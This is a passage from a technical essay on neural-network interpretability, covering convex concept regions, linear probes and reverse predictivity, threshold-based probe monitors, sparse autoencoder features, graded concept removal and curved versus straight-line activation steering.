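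Tětková, Brüsch and colleagues (2023), in *On convex decision regions in deep network representations*, used two measures to test how convex classes are in networks for images, speech, text, movement data and blood cells. They defined a class as the set of inputs the model gave the same label. If a network had not yet learned the labels, they trained a linear layer at its end to predict them.

- For Euclidean convexity, they took two activations from the same class, marked ten evenly spaced points on the line between them, and ran each point through the rest of the network. The score is the share of these points that the network assigned to the same class.
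- For graph convexity, they linked every activation to its ten nearest neighbours and found the shortest path between two members of a class. The score is the share of the stops on that path that belong to the class.

Both scores were well above what random labels would give, and they generally rose when the researchers trained the whole network on the labels. Some of this convexity is guaranteed, because a class in the last layer consists of all the points where its linear score is highest, and such a region is always convex. The results from earlier layers are more informative because classes don't have to be convex there.

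Tětková and colleagues also found that classes with more convex regions before this further training tended to be easier for the network to recognise afterwards. The correlations were 0.22 for graph convexity and 0.24 for Euclidean convexity, so convexity accounted for only about 5 or 6 per cent of the variation between classes. Jensen (2025) describes the relationship more strongly in *Peeking inside AI brains*, their university's article about the *Nature Communications* version, saying that more convex regions mean better learning. Dorszewski, Tětková and colleagues (2025) found in a related study of image networks, *Connecting Concept Convexity and Human-Machine Alignment in Deep Neural Networks*, that convexity also correlates with how closely a network's representations match human behaviour.

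A gap between classes does not raise either measure of convexity. Both halves of the evenly filled line are convex, although they touch. A gap that splits one class into two clusters can lower its graph convexity, because every path between the clusters may run through another class, or there may be no path, which counts as zero. Tětková and colleagues found graph convexity below 100 per cent in the last layer, even though the classes there are convex by the Euclidean definition.

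*Into the Rabbit Hull* (2025) applies the theory directly to interpretability. It proposes that image networks represent concepts as convex regions, with extreme examples serving as prototypes.

Requiring a concept to be convex is too strict, because it excludes some concepts that are easy to understand. "Red or blue" is not convex, since the shades between red and blue include purple. Convexity also allows some concepts that a single linear boundary cannot separate, such as neutral reviews, which lie between negative and positive reviews on a line.

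### Why decodability is too weak

Even if interpretability does not require clusters, a linear probe's ability to read a concept is not enough to show that the concept is interpretable, because probes can also read concepts from untrained networks. *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?* (Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt, 2026) explains why, using a known result about random features.

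Suppose a network computes *d* random functions of its input *x*, such as cosine waves with random frequencies. Call them ψ₁(*x*), ψ₂(*x*) and so on. Now take some quantity *z*(*x*), such as the position of an object in a picture. If *z* is smooth enough, we can write it as a weighted average over all the random functions the network might have drawn, with a weight β for each. The functions it did draw are a sample from that population, so they give an estimate:

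*ẑ*(*x*) = (1/*d*) × [β₁ψ₁(*x*) + β₂ψ₂(*x*) + … + β_dψ_d(*x*)]

Using more random functions makes the estimate more accurate, just as a larger sample does in an opinion poll. The expected squared error is at most *K*²*R*²/*d*, where *d* is the number of random functions, *K* is the largest value a function can take, and *R*² limits the average squared weight. Doubling the number of functions therefore halves the maximum expected error. A quantity that changes abruptly needs larger weights, and so more functions to keep the same error bound.

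A linear probe computes a weighted sum of a network's outputs. If a random network is wide enough, such a sum can estimate almost any smooth quantity, so a quantity can be linearly decodable even if training did not add it to the network. Control tasks do not rule this out, because they test what a probe can memorise and not what training has added.

Kutluozen and colleagues contrast this with what they call a linear world model, in which a linear function of the quantities of interest accounts for most of the variation in the activations. They propose three tests to tell the two apart.

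**Reverse predictivity.** An ordinary probe predicts the quantities *z* from the activation *h*. This test predicts the whole activation from the quantities:

*R*²_rev = 1 − E‖*h* − (*Wz* + μ)‖² / E‖*h* − E*h*‖²

where E denotes an average over inputs and *Wz* + μ is the best linear prediction. Suppose one of 768 independent coordinates holds the concept and the others, with equal variance, hold something else. The forward *R*² is 1, but the reverse *R*² is 1/768, or about 0.001.

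There is also a ceiling on this score. If there are *r* independent quantities, a linear prediction can cover at most *r* directions, so it cannot explain more than the variance in the *r* directions along which the activations vary most:

*C*_r = (λ₁ + … + λ_r) / (λ₁ + … + λ_d)

Here λ₁ is the variance along the direction of greatest variation, λ₂ the variance along the next, and so on.

**Spectral concentration** tests whether the quantities lie along those leading directions. For each of the top *r* directions, we compute *R*²ᵢ, the share of the direction's variance that the quantities predict linearly. We then average these shares, (*R*²₁ + … + *R*²_r)/*r*.

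To test transfer, we fit a probe, *w*·*h* + *b*, under one condition, such as one drawing style, and measure how well its output correlates with *z* under another.

### A simulation without clusters

Kutluozen and colleagues checked the tests on data where they knew the answer. They drew pairs of numbers uniformly from a square, converted each pair into 256 random cosine waves, and passed the waves through a small network. One version was untrained, and others were trained to recover the original two numbers, with or without a penalty on large weights. The results below are for networks with 1,024 outputs.

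| Network | Forward *R*² | Reverse *R*² | Spectral concentration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 1.00 | About 0.2 | 0.71 |
| Trained without the penalty | 1.00 | 0.78 | Close to 1 |
| Trained with the penalty | 1.00 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Reverse predictivity distinguished the three networks, which an ordinary probe could not do. The network needs large weights to read a number from a direction with little variance, so penalising large weights encourages it to give the two numbers more of the variance. Spectral concentration was less useful at this width because the untrained network also scored fairly high.

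The activations of each network formed an unbroken sheet rather than clusters, because the inputs filled the square without gaps and the networks were continuous functions. The sheet was almost perfectly flat in the network trained with the penalty and saddle-shaped in the untrained one. Activations can therefore meet this strict standard for a linear representation almost perfectly without forming clusters.

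### DINOv3 and raw pixels

The researchers then tested DINOv3, a large image network that Meta trained without labels, on computer-drawn scenes of four people and two animals. They recorded the positions of the six figures in each scene as 12 numbers.

A linear probe on DINOv3 predicted the positions with a forward *R*² of 0.88, but the reverse *R*² was only 0.18. For an untrained version, the figures were 0.33 and 0.02, though the forward *R*² rose to 0.66 after the researchers tuned the probe's penalty on large weights. DINOv3 reached about 31 per cent of its ceiling on reverse predictivity, compared with 4 per cent for the untrained version. Probes also partly transferred to a second drawing style. Kutluozen and colleagues conclude that DINOv3 lies between a random feature map and a linear world model.

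A control experiment in their appendix complicates this conclusion. They ran the same tests on the images themselves, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels. The pixels had a forward *R*² of 0.995 and a reverse *R*² of 0.17, which is 42 per cent of their ceiling. On these measures, DINOv3 represents the positions no more linearly than the pixels do. Some other untrained networks also had higher reverse scores than their trained versions, particularly on pictures of a single object against a plain background, where position and size account for much of the variation between pixels.

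A low reverse *R*² does not mean that a concept is uninterpretable, because it depends on how much else the network represents. A general-purpose network should represent many things besides the position of six figures. From the smallest to the largest DINOv3 model tested, the forward *R*² rose from 0.86 to 0.91 while the reverse *R*² fell from 0.26 to 0.17.

The test also gives low scores to curved representations. If activations lie evenly around a circle and encode only the angle, predicting them linearly from the angle gives a reverse *R*² of only 0.30. Reverse predictivity measures how much of a representation can be predicted linearly from a concept. It is useful to report alongside a probe's accuracy, but it would be a poor definition of interpretability.

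### Four claims about arithmetic

Kumar, Prasad and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds*, separate four claims that researchers often infer from one successful probe. To study how GPT-J, Llama 3.1 8B and Pythia 6.9B add and multiply numbers of up to two digits, they analyzed the activation at the equals sign. Their running example is 23 × 17 = 391. They examined 108 concepts, such as the digits of each number, the carries and the final answer, and tested each combination of concept, model and layer separately.

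A concept is decodable if the average activation changes more with the concept's value than it does when the values are shuffled. In the unaltered activations, 89 per cent of the 1,620 combinations met this condition, which is weaker than accurate prediction on new problems, but the directions for different concepts overlapped heavily.

**Shape** means that the activations follow a particular curve. Kumar and colleagues compared six named shapes, including a line, a circle and a helix, with a smooth baseline curve. They accepted a shape only if it was about 150 times better supported than the baseline, and they required even stronger support for concepts with few values. The best-supported shape was usually a helix whose radius changes with the concept's value, which they call a ribbon.

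**Ownership** means that the shape belongs to the concept and not to a related one. In the example, the last digit of the answer is 1 because 3 × 7 = 21, so a probe for the last digit might be detecting the product 21 instead. The researchers removed the directions of related concepts and fitted the shapes again. They counted a shape as owned if the evidence for it became stronger, and as inherited otherwise.

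**Causal use** means that the model's output depends on the shape. To test this, they replaced the part of the activation along the shape's directions with its average. They counted the shape as used if this changed the correct answer's score by at least 0.5 more than the same replacement along random directions did.

The ownership and causal tests covered 1,330 cases, including repeats of the same combinations with the activations altered in two ways. Concepts owned their shapes in 253 cases (19 per cent). The model used 41 per cent of the owned shapes and 42 per cent of the inherited ones, so ownership is a poor predictor of use. Only 46 cases, representing 26 distinct combinations, passed all four tests.

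The low number is partly due to the strict rule for ownership. The evidence has to increase after the removal, so a shape that remains in a weaker form still counts as inherited. The last digit of the answer is determined by another quantity on the list, so Kumar and colleagues expected it to fail the ownership test, and it did in all 30 of its cases. But a person can easily understand what "the last digit of the answer" means, and removing its shape lowered the score of the correct answer in all three models. For interpretability, decodability and causal use seem more important than ownership, which is mainly useful for avoiding giving a direction the wrong name.

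None of the four tests measures gaps between clusters. A shape can pass whether the activations for 3 and 4 form separate clusters or overlap, because the fitted curve only has to run close to the activations for each value.

### Standards that accept a line and reject clusters

Two extreme examples show which of these standards depend on clusters. They are sentiment on the evenly filled line, which has no clusters, and colour on the XOR square, which has four tight ones. The table includes Crabbé and van der Schaar's proposed density condition, which requires close neighbours in a dense area to fall on the same side of the boundary.

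| Standard | Sentiment on an unbroken line | Colour in four tight clusters |
|---|---|---|
| Linear decodability | Passes | Fails with logistic regression |
| Reverse probing | Passes if the labels match the segments | Passes if the labels include shape |
| Convex regions | Passes | Fails, though each cluster is convex |
| Reverse predictivity | Passes | Fails, with a score of zero |
| The four arithmetic tests | Can pass, since a line is one of the shapes | Fails on decodability |
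| Density condition, applied strictly | Fails | Passes |

Only the density condition requires sparse space at the boundary. The unbroken line meets most of the other standards, and colour fails them despite its perfect clusters, because these standards depend on how the groups are arranged, not on whether gaps separate them.

Researchers could still define a concept by the density condition, but that definition would exclude smooth directions that people can explain and the model uses. It seems more reasonable to require clusters only for the narrower claim that the network divides its inputs into separate kinds.

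## What a graded account would change in interpretability methods

Many interpretability tools treat a concept as either present or absent. A monitor either raises an alarm or doesn't, and a researcher who wants to remove a concept may set the neurons that respond to it to zero. These tools can still work on a concept that varies by degree, but someone has to choose a dividing line because no gap separates "present" from "absent".

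### Probes and monitors

A monitor is a probe that runs while people use a model and raises an alarm when its score passes a threshold. Suppose one scores requests to a chatbot for harmful intent. The scores of harmless requests follow a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and those of harmful requests follow the same curve shifted to a mean of 2. The curves overlap so much that there is no valley between them where a threshold would naturally go. If 100 of every 10,000 requests are harmful, two possible thresholds give these results:

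| Threshold | Harmful requests caught | Harmful requests missed | False alarms | Share of alarms that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84 | 16 | 1,571 | 5% |
| 2 | 50 | 50 | 225 | 18% |

Lowering the threshold from 2 to 1 catches 34 more harmful requests and adds about 1,350 false alarms, or about 39 for each extra catch. This is worthwhile if missing a harmful request is worse than 39 false alarms, which can't be determined from the activations because it depends on how dangerous the requests are and how much time the reviewers have. If the two means were ten standard deviations apart, the choice between thresholds of 4 and 6 would hardly matter because both would produce almost no errors.

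Choosing the threshold by formula also involves a judgement about how much each kind of error matters. *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested ways to detect and steer hundreds of concepts in two of Google's Gemma-2 language models. One comparison set each method's threshold to maximise F1, the harmonic mean of the share of alarms that are correct and the share of positive cases caught. Reducing positive cases from half of the data to about 1 per cent lowered the linear probe's F1 from 0.91 to 0.68 at layer 10 of the smaller model. In the chatbot example, the threshold with the highest F1 is about 2.5, which misses about two thirds of the harmful requests. That miss rate might suit a search tool, but probably not a monitor for dangerous requests.

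A probe's probabilities also need checking. In a calibrated probe, for example, about 30 per cent of the inputs given a probability of 30 per cent are positive. Suppose a logistic probe is fitted to equal numbers of harmless and harmful requests and is calibrated on that data. It converts a score of 2 into an 88 per cent probability that a request is harmful. When only one request in a hundred is harmful, the true probability at that score is about 7 per cent. Subtracting 4.6, the natural logarithm of 99, from the probe's constant *b* corrects this without changing how it ranks requests. Accuracy on balanced data and AUROC would not reveal the problem, so it helps to report calibration on data with the same proportion of harmful requests as the probe will meet in use.

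For a graded concept, a calibrated probability can still be ambiguous. A probability of one half could mean that a review is clearly lukewarm, or that the probe's evidence fits a glowing review and a scathing one equally well. A second probe that predicts people's average rating, reported with its typical error, would help distinguish these cases. Such ratings sometimes already exist, as they do for the sentences that Bhattacharya and colleagues divided into simple and complex by average rating. The test set should also include intermediate cases, because a probe's accuracy on clear cases poorly predicts its performance on borderline ones.

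Researchers can also train a family of probes, one for each level of the concept. In *The Shape of Beliefs*, Sarfati, Bigelow and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 3.2 long lists of whole numbers drawn from a bell curve. After about 100 numbers, the model's predictions for the next one roughly matched the curve. The researchers then trained a classifier with a separate set of weights for each of nine means of the curve, from 300 to 700 in steps of 50. Its accuracy on held-out data rose from 0.87 at the first layer to 0.99 at the last, and the weights changed smoothly from one mean to the next.

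This accuracy is not evidence of nine natural clusters. The average of 400 such numbers is typically off by only about 5, while the chosen means are 50 apart, so any good estimate of the mean would fall into nine groups. Probes also worked only locally, which is a more useful finding for monitors. A probe that Sarfati and colleagues trained to tell 300 from 350 did worse on pairs of means farther along the range. Good performance at one level of a concept may not carry over to another, so developers should test a monitor at several levels.

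### Features that cut up a curve

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) has to reconstruct each activation from only a few features. When activations lie along a curve, this encourages the SAE to use a different feature for each short stretch. Suppose activations lie evenly around a circle and the SAE may use only one feature at a time. With eight evenly spaced directions, each feature covers an arc of 45 degrees, and the reconstruction recovers about 95 per cent of the activations' squared length. With sixteen, it recovers almost 99 per cent. The features then look like eight or sixteen separate categories, although the circle has no gaps.

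Goodfire's *The World Inside Neural Networks* describes a curve in a language model along which words are ordered by how well they rhyme with "-ore". It runs from perfect rhymes such as "door", through near-rhymes such as "car", to poor rhymes such as "wire". An SAE needed many features to reconstruct this curve, and the article lists 23 of them with automatically generated descriptions. Several are for words that begin with "Hor", "Port", "Mor" or "Cor". Others are for geometry problems about triangles, the names of parties in legal opinions, and boundaries between XML tags. None of the descriptions mentions rhyme, so someone who read them one at a time would probably miss what the features have in common.

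*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* distinguishes three ways an SAE can represent a curve. In capture, a small fixed group of features is active everywhere on the curve, and their strengths give the position. In shattering, separate features cover separate stretches. Dilution is a mixture of the two, in which many partly redundant features overlap. The researchers trained five types of SAE on Llama 3.1 8B and found mostly dilution. Fully reconstructing a curve took many more features than the curve had dimensions. On the curve for calendar years, some features responded to the final digit, and so were active once a decade, while others responded to the decade itself.

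A graded account could also explain why sparse autoencoders trained from different starting points often learn different features, since there are many equally good ways to divide a curve.

The paper's remedy is to regroup features according to when they are active. For each input, let *s*ᵢ be 1 if feature *i* is active and −1 if not. The researchers fit a model from physics, the Ising model, in which the probability of a pattern of active features is

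*p*(*s*) ∝ exp(Σ *J*ᵢⱼ*s*ᵢ*s*ⱼ + Σ *h*ᵢ*s*ᵢ)

where the first sum covers every pair of features and the second every single feature. The numbers *h*ᵢ account for how often each feature is active overall. The coupling *J*ᵢⱼ is positive if two features tend to be active together and negative if they tend to exclude each other, after allowing for all the other features. Features that divide a curve between them exclude each other, so the method groups features with strong couplings of either sign.

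In Llama, this recovered groups for temperature, colour and political bias, and one the researchers had not looked for, which tracks the degree of measurement error in scientific writing. Comparing the features' directions worked much less well, because features for neighbouring stretches of a curve can point in quite different directions. But the comparison of grouping methods covered only three concepts with three features each, and the researchers call regrouping "a workaround, not a solution".

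Regrouping also can't show whether a concept is continuous. If each weekday had its own isolated cluster and its own feature, those seven features would be just as mutually exclusive as features along an unbroken curve. To distinguish the two cases, we would still need to see where the activations of intermediate inputs fall.

Single features can make poor detectors because of splitting, but also because the wrong feature was chosen. In the experiments of Wu and colleagues, SAE features chosen by their automated descriptions detected concepts with an average AUROC of 0.695. Using labelled examples to choose the best feature for each concept raised the average to 0.917. Many concepts therefore had a feature that tracked them fairly well, but choosing by description missed it.

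### Removing a concept by degrees

Researchers sometimes remove a concept by full masking, which sets the neurons most active for that concept to zero. This also removes whatever else those neurons represent. *LEACE* avoids the problem by equalising class means instead of zeroing neurons. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues, 2026) reduces each activation according to how typical it is of the unwanted concept.

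Their method, Attenuation via Posterior Probabilities (APP), first estimates the distribution of each neuron's activation for every concept in a data set. If neuron *j* has activation *x*, and *f*ᵢ(*x*) is the density of that value for concept *i*, the probability that the activation came from concept *i* is

πᵢ(*x*) = *f*ᵢ(*x*) / Σₘ *f*ₘ(*x*)

with all concepts treated as equally common. To remove concept *i*, APP replaces *x* with (1 − πᵢ(*x*))*x*. It leaves the activation alone if it is more than 2.5 standard deviations from the concept's mean, where the estimates are unreliable.

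Suppose a neuron's activation averages 60 for sports articles and 40 for business articles, with a standard deviation of 10 for both. To remove the sports concept, APP reduces an activation of 60 to about 7, one of 50 to 25, and one of 40 to about 35. Full masking would reduce all three to zero.

The researchers tested this on Gemma-2-2B and a DeepSeek-R1 model, using both the models' own neurons and SAE features. They measured selectivity, which is the drop in accuracy on the target concept minus the average drop on the others. They also measured the rise in perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting text. These are the results for one of the Gemma SAEs with about 65,000 features:

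| Data set | APP: selectivity (points) | APP: rise in perplexity | Full masking: selectivity (points) | Full masking: rise in perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 30.2 | 0.34 | 0.0 | 1.71 |
| News topics | 60.1 | 0.23 | 60.2 | 4.76 |
| Emotions | 23.1 | 0.08 | 12.0 | 5.46 |
| Encyclopaedia categories | 39.9 | 0.11 | 27.5 | 3.89 |
| Named entities | 50.7 | 0.16 | 38.2 | 3.05 |

Across the Gemma SAEs, full masking was the worst of five methods on 36 of 40 measures of selectivity, and it always raised perplexity the most. On Gemma's own neurons, it was more selective than APP for encyclopaedia categories and named entities, but it raised perplexity by 11 to 24 points across the five data sets, while APP raised it by less than 0.6.

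Besides being graded, APP differs from full masking by adjusting every neuron in the layer and taking the other concepts into account. Adaptive dampening is a closer comparison to full masking because it changes the same kind of highly active neurons, but by an amount that depends on how far each activation is from the concept's mean. On the SAE in the table, it was more selective than full masking on three of the five data sets and less selective on two, while raising perplexity by only 0.2 to 0.5. Partial suppression clearly does less damage to the model's general abilities, but much of APP's greater selectivity may come from accounting for what else each neuron represents.

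Most of these concepts were categories, such as nouns or sports articles, so the experiments support graded suppression of overlapping activations, but not of graded concepts specifically. Separation was also useful. Fereidouni and colleagues scored how distinct each neuron's activations were for different concepts, from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for no overlap. A layer's average score correlated with selectivity at 0.77 for partial methods and 0.66 for full masking. But a high score doesn't require a gap. A neuron whose activations for two concepts follow equal bell curves two standard deviations apart scores about 0.70, even though the combined distribution has only one peak.

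### The mountain car

Steering usually means adding a fixed vector to an activation, which moves it in a straight line. If a concept's values lie along a curve, a straight path between two of them leaves the curve and may pass through activations that the network does not normally produce.

Goodfire's researchers demonstrated this with the mountain car, a standard test for learning algorithms in which a car must build up speed to escape a valley. They trained a small network to predict the next video frame from the current frame and the driver's action. The network's encoder turns each frame into 64 numbers. When the researchers plotted these activations, they found a thin curve on which frames with the car in nearby positions lay close together.

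In *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, researchers moved the activation for a car at position −0.4 to the activation for position 0.4 in 20 steps, along either a straight path or the curve. Along the straight path, the network produced frames of a blurred or ambiguously placed car, which then jumped to its destination. Along the curve, the car moved smoothly up the hill. Goodfire adds that some straight paths cross another part of the curve, where the car suddenly appears at the position that part represents.

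The distance between a straight path and the curve depends on how much of the curve the path skips. On a circular arc, the midpoint of a straight path between two values 60 degrees apart is only 13 per cent of the radius away from the arc. If the values are at opposite ends of a semicircle, the midpoint is a full radius away. Small straight steps may therefore work well even when the representation is strongly curved.

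In this example, the car's position varies continuously, and frames from intermediate positions fill the curve between any two points. The empty regions lie off the curve. A researcher who looked only at the straight line between two activations would find empty space and might wrongly conclude that the activations belong to separate clusters.

The decoded frames are the best evidence here. The researchers also calculated how probable each position was at every step, based on the activation's distance from the average activation for each range of positions. A path through those averages will score well on that measure almost by construction.

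### Curved paths in language models

The same paper compares the two kinds of path in Llama 3.1 8B. The prompts were questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, with similar questions about months, letters and people's ages. For each task, the researchers fitted one curve through the average activations for the possible answers and another through the model's usual output probabilities. They then steered from one answer to another and measured how far the outputs strayed from the second curve, using the distance

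*d*(*p*, *q*) = −log Σᵢ √(*p*ᵢ*q*ᵢ)

between two sets of probabilities *p* and *q*. It is zero when they are identical. The table gives the total distance over a whole path, so lower is better.

| Task | Straight path | Path along the curve |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.93 | 0.34 |
| Months | 1.09 | 0.36 |
| Letters | 6.95 | 2.42 |
| Ages | 13.49 | 5.21 |

On average, the curved paths kept outputs 2.8 times closer to normal than the straight paths did. Probability passed from Monday to Tuesday to Wednesday along the curved paths, but jumped between days that are not neighbours along the straight ones. Near the middle of the straight paths, an unrelated word was sometimes more probable than any single day.

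The researchers also worked backwards, searching for activations that would make the outputs change in the natural order. The resulting paths followed the activation curve more closely than straight lines did, with *R*² values of 0.47 to 0.78 compared with 0.23 to 0.42. This makes it less likely that the curve is just an artifact of the fitting method.

Both kinds of steering end at the same activation, so the difference matters only if steering stops partway. The results also don't show that the concepts are continuous, because the curve is interpolated between average activations, and Gupta and colleagues found little between weekdays.

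The number lists that Sarfati and colleagues used are a better test in this respect, because the mean of a bell curve can take any value. They took activations from lists with a mean of 300 and moved them towards those for a mean of 700, intending to stop at 500. Steering in a straight line raised the mean of the model's predictions to 500 but also made them much more spread out. For comparison, an even mixture of the two original bell curves, each with a standard deviation of 100, has a mean of 500 and a standard deviation of about 224. Steering along the curve of activations changed the mean and kept the standard deviation close to 100.

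Steering with the family of probes also kept the spread fairly stable, though only for means between about 300 and 500, while steering along a single direction from the probes did not keep it stable. The researchers acknowledge that they studied only numbers, and that a continuous scale is harder to find for most concepts in ordinary language.

*Why Steering Works* (2026) offers a more general model of the damage, in which the loss of ability depends on how far steering in a straight line moves an activation from the region where activations normally lie. The loss grows slowly if the steering direction is roughly parallel to that region and quickly if the direction cuts across it. Steering towards a region's centroid, as Shafran and colleagues did, is another way to stay near normal activations.

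### How well simple linear methods do

The *AXBENCH* results are a good reason to keep using linear methods. The simplest method, the difference between class means, detected concepts with an average AUROC of 0.942, and a linear probe reached 0.940. Both did slightly better than a language model that judged the text directly from a description of the concept, which reached 0.929. The benchmark tested only whether these methods could detect a concept, not how well they could measure how strongly it was present.

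Steering was much harder. Wu and colleagues had a language model give the steered text three grades from 0 to 2, for how well it expressed the concept, followed the instruction and read fluently. They combined the grades with a harmonic mean, so one poor grade sharply lowers the score.

| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.938 | 0.543 |
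| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

ReFT-r1 learns a single direction for both detection and steering, and its steering score was more than twice that of the difference of means. Both methods steer in a straight line, so much of the reason for the low steering scores is the choice of direction rather than curved representations. Prompting still did better than ReFT-r1, and the benchmark did not include steering along a curve.

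A direction that is excellent for reading a concept can be poor for changing it. Suppose one coordinate holds the concept plus some noise, and a second holds only the same noise. The best probe subtracts the second coordinate from the first to cancel the noise, so its weights are (1, −1). But the classes differ only in the first coordinate, so the difference between their means points along (1, 0). Adding the probe's weights to an activation would also change the second coordinate, which is unrelated to the concept. This may partly explain why the linear probe steered so badly, and it can happen whether the concept is graded or forms clusters.

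### Separation and control

Clusters might matter for steering a model even if they don't matter for decoding a concept. Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, using Llama 2 7B and 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about the behaviour and attitudes of AI assistants. Each question had one answer that matched the behaviour its set was about and one that did not. They recorded the model's activations for both answers, averaged the differences, and added the result to its activations on new questions.

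On average this made the matching answer more likely, but it made that answer less likely for about a third of the questions. The share of reversals ranged from 3 to 50 per cent across sets. The researchers then projected the activations onto the line through the two class means and calculated *d*′, the distance between the means in standard deviations. Sets with a higher *d*′ had larger steering effects and fewer reversals. The activations gathered tightly around the two means without overlapping in the most steerable sets, but overlapped heavily in the least steerable ones.

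Steering therefore works better when the classes are better separated, at least in these tests. Part of the reason may be that Braun and colleagues added the difference between the means as the steering vector, so the vector was larger when the means were farther apart. That could explain the larger effects, but it less obviously explains why there were fewer reversals.

Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the test to six models and 38 data sets. They measured separation with a signal-to-noise ratio,

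SNR = ‖μ‖² / (Tr(Σ⁺) + Tr(Σ⁻))

where μ is the difference between the class means, and Tr(Σ⁺) and Tr(Σ⁻) are the total variances within the two classes. This ratio correlated with steerability at 0.76 overall and at 0.69 to 0.82 within each model. The correlation was still 0.74 after they allowed for differences between data sets, and also when they allowed for differences between layers. The intrinsic dimension of the activation differences was a much weaker predictor.

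Like the silhouette, the ratio doesn't measure gaps. It is about 0.004 both for the two bell-shaped classes in 4,096 dimensions and for the evenly filled line with 4,095 noise coordinates. The correlation therefore shows that steering works better when the class means are far apart relative to the spread, but it doesn't show that steering needs empty space between the classes.

Bhattarai and Alhanai suggest that a high ratio helps because it indicates that researchers have found the right direction. To check this, they created artificial activations by adding a known concept direction to many irrelevant ones. The ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the estimated direction matched the true one. They note that their results are correlational, so a third factor could affect both separation and steerability.

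This explanation fits another finding by Braun and colleagues, that steering worked better when the differences between matching and non-matching answers pointed in similar directions across questions. A graded concept that follows a straight direction can meet this condition perfectly.

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists other possible reasons why steering fails. The steering direction may be entangled with other concepts, the strength needed may vary between inputs, and the right direction may depend on the context. These problems could occur whether a concept is graded or clustered.

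The questions in both studies had only two answers, so neither study can show how steering affects intermediate cases. Researchers could take reviews at several levels of sentiment, add the same vector to the model's activations for each one, and ask people to rate what the model writes. If sentiment varies continuously along a straight line, the ratings should shift by similar amounts at every level, except at the ends of the scale. If the reviews form separate clusters, adding a small vector may have little effect until an activation gets close to the next cluster, and then the ratings should change suddenly.
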